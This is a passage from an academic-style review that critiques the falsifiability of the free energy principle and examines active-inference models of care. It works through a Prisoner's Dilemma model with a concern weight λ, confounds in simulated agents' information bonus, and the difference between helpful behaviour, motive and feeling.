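Critics also complain, more broadly, that no observation could count against the free energy principle. Its proponents partly agree. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which describes how a ball moves but not how to throw one. If its proofs are correct, the principle cannot be false as mathematics, but the claim that it applies to a particular class of things can still be false.

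*The myth of the Bayesian brain* (Mangalam, 2025) also argues that the applications are too flexible, because researchers often choose priors after seeing the data and can adjust them to fit almost any result. It adds that defenders respond with metaphor when asked for a mechanism, then claim a mechanism when critics object to the metaphor. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a preprint, goes further, calling the free energy principle fundamentally unscientific. *Prediction in action*, a review more favourable to active inference, acknowledges the criticism that distinct predictions are hard to derive and tries to answer it.

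Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, regards the free energy principle as a mathematical structure, and the demand that it be falsifiable as a category error. A scientific model consists of a mathematical structure and an interpretation of what that structure represents. Alfred Lotka proposed a set of equations for chemical reactions in 1910, and Vito Volterra later used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish became more common in the Adriatic when fishing almost stopped during the First World War. If the fish had behaved differently, Volterra's model of the Adriatic would have been wrong, but the equations would not have been.

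This defence protects the principle but makes it uninformative about care, since a devoted parent and a neglectful one both conform to it. A particular model with a particular interpretation could be informative, such as the claim that a certain person plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed λ.

That claim could turn out to be false. With the usual payoffs, the advantage of cooperating in a single round is 5λ − p − 1, where p is the expected probability that the other player cooperates. For every λ, this advantage falls as p rises. So someone who plays each stranger once, cooperating when they expect cooperation and defecting when they expect defection, does the opposite of what the rule predicts. An experimenter could test this by asking people what they expect and comparing their answers with their choices. If many people followed this pattern, no value of λ would make the fixed-weight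 model fit them.

A modeller could save active inference itself by adding a preference for fairness or reciprocity to the prior. Mangalam objects to this flexibility, but it is harmless if researchers treat the result as a new model and test it on new data. Gershman argues that a unifying theory is useful only if researchers can test the preferences, the predictions and the approximation separately, so that they can tell which is at fault when a model fails. The λ model is unusually well suited to this because its parts are few and visible.

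Albarracin and colleagues have already withdrawn their general conclusion about planning further ahead, and their revised planner no longer divides a plan's score by its length. This corrected a claim about a program, but nobody has yet tested the model against data from people or animals.

### Testing the common currency

Albarracin and colleagues write that any architecture, whether or not it uses active inference, should reproduce their main result if it separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's outcomes. In their view, active inference contributes a common measure. It expresses the agent's own preferences, the partner's welfare and the value of information as expected free energy, so the agent can trade them off in a single sum. A reinforcement learning agent could make the same trade-off, but they say its designer would have to add curiosity and concern separately.

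In the full theory, curiosity does follow from the formula for expected free energy, G, because information gain follows from that formula. But the formula for an agent's own G doesn't include any other agent's G, so the researchers add concern for others as an extra term with a weight, λ, just as a reinforcement learning designer would.

Putting payoffs and information in the same unit also does not determine how much one counts relative to the other. In the working program, the two welfare terms are expected payoffs, while the information bonus is in nats. Suppose cooperating is worth 0.4 points less than defecting but gives 0.5 nats more information about the partner. The agent favours cooperating by 0.1. Recording every payoff in units a tenth of the size would make the loss 4, and the agent would favour defecting by 3.5. Turning payoffs into a preference prior would put everything into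 nats, but the modeller would still have to choose β, which sets how many nats a point is worth.

The experiments also do not isolate the effect of the information bonus. Albarracin and colleagues switch it on together with learning about the partner, so any change could come from either. They acknowledge that separating the two will need "a dedicated ablation", an experiment that removes only one of them.

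The one-round formula gives some indication of what such an experiment would find. Suppose both agents have the same λ, predict each other's rate of cooperation P accurately, and receive no information bonus. P then satisfies

P = σ(4(5λ − P − 1))

and both cooperate with probability P². The table compares this with the simulated rates of mutual cooperation.

| λ | Simulation, learning and bonus off | Simulation, learning and bonus on | Formula, accurate predictions and no bonus |
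|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.195 | 0.250 |
| 0.4 | 0.285 | 0.530 | 0.547 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| 0.7 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

Turning on learning and the bonus together raised cooperation a lot at λ = 0.3 and 0.4, but better prediction alone could explain the increase. Without learning, the cooperation rate at λ = 0.3 matches the formula's result for two agents that are each certain the other will cooperate. Each then has an incentive to defect, and both expectations turn out to be wrong. Accurate predictions remove much of that incentive.

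The combined effect was smaller when the partner had λ = 0.7 and cooperated almost every time. Mutual cooperation rose from 1.8 to 2.2 per cent when the agent's own λ was 0.2, from 11.7 to 13.7 per cent at 0.3, and from 46.9 to 52.8 per cent at 0.4. The softmax would produce each of these rises if cooperating became worth about 0.05 points more. That increase in value might have come from the bonus, or from a learned prediction that the partner cooperates 95 per cent of the time instead of always.

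A better test would attach a penalty to gathering information. Suppose an agent has to set the heating for a housemate on ten evenings and does not know whether the housemate prefers warm or cold. Each correct evening adds 1 point, and asking subtracts 1. Guessing the same way every evening scores 5 on average, while asking first scores 10 − 1 = 9. An ordinary planner that values the housemate's comfort will therefore ask, even without a bonus for curiosity. Gershman makes the general point that seeking information follows from planning a sequence of decisions.

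The information bonus would change the agent's behavior after the tenth evening, when the answer can no longer help anyone. The ordinary planner would not give up any points to ask, whereas an agent with the bonus would give up as many as 0.69, if one nat is worth one point. The distinctive prediction from the information term is therefore curiosity about another person, which a selfish agent in this model has to the same degree.

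### Behaviour, motive and feeling

"Care" can mean a disposition to help, a motive for helping, or a feeling such as tenderness or worry. The feeling and the help don't always occur together, since a nurse may look after a patient well despite disliking them, and a very worried friend may do nothing useful.

The models are best at describing dispositions. λ and w specify what an agent will do across a range of situations, including some that never arise. But behaviour in a single task may not reveal which disposition an agent has. Albarracin and colleagues gave agents a negative weight on their own payoff and a positive weight on their partner's, and pairs of these agents cooperated in every round. The most cooperative pairs with ordinary weights did so in 98.3 per cent of rounds, so cooperation in this game barely distinguishes wanting to lose from wanting the partner to gain.

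An agent's motive for helping is what the help is for. Researchers can identify a program's motive, in a limited sense, by reading the code and changing one part at a time. If the partner's payoff raises an action's score even when the agent can gain nothing from the action, the program has something like a non-instrumental reason to help. Reading the code also helps researchers avoid misdescribing an agent's motives. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma agents contain preference vectors that look like motives but do not determine their moves.

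We cannot read a brain's computations directly, and the free energy principle does not identify them. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston writes that neural activity looks "as if" the brain were making inferences, and that this equivalence is open to several interpretations. He compares it to treating the moon as a sphere, which describes its orbit exactly but is no use for landing there. Kirchhoff replies in *Response to Karl Friston* that even the description of the orbit is exact only in an idealised setting without other influences. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) calls this kind of inference "a useful explanatory fiction" that the object itself may or may not entertain. By the same reasoning, a person may act as if λ were 0.4 without anything in their brain representing another person's welfare and multiplying it by 0.4.

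Albarracin and colleagues say that their framework can be used to ask what separates computational empathy from genuine concern, but cannot yet answer that question. Because they set λ themselves, the model shows the effects of valuing another's outcomes but does not explain where that valuing comes from. In what they call a coarse analogy, they compare an agent with a low λ and a good model of its partner to people with psychopathic traits, who may understand others well but feel little remorse.

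The analogy covers the understanding and the lack of concern, but the remorse has no counterpart in the model. An agent with λ = 0.6 that defects by chance gives its partner a worse round, then chooses again by the same rule, which has no term for regret. Feng and colleagues label one of their variables "pain", and Yoshida and Man describe a partner's hunger as distressing, but these are names for numbers that affect learning or choice. The simulations don't test whether an agent feels anything, and an agent could pass all four tests for a definition of care without feeling anything.
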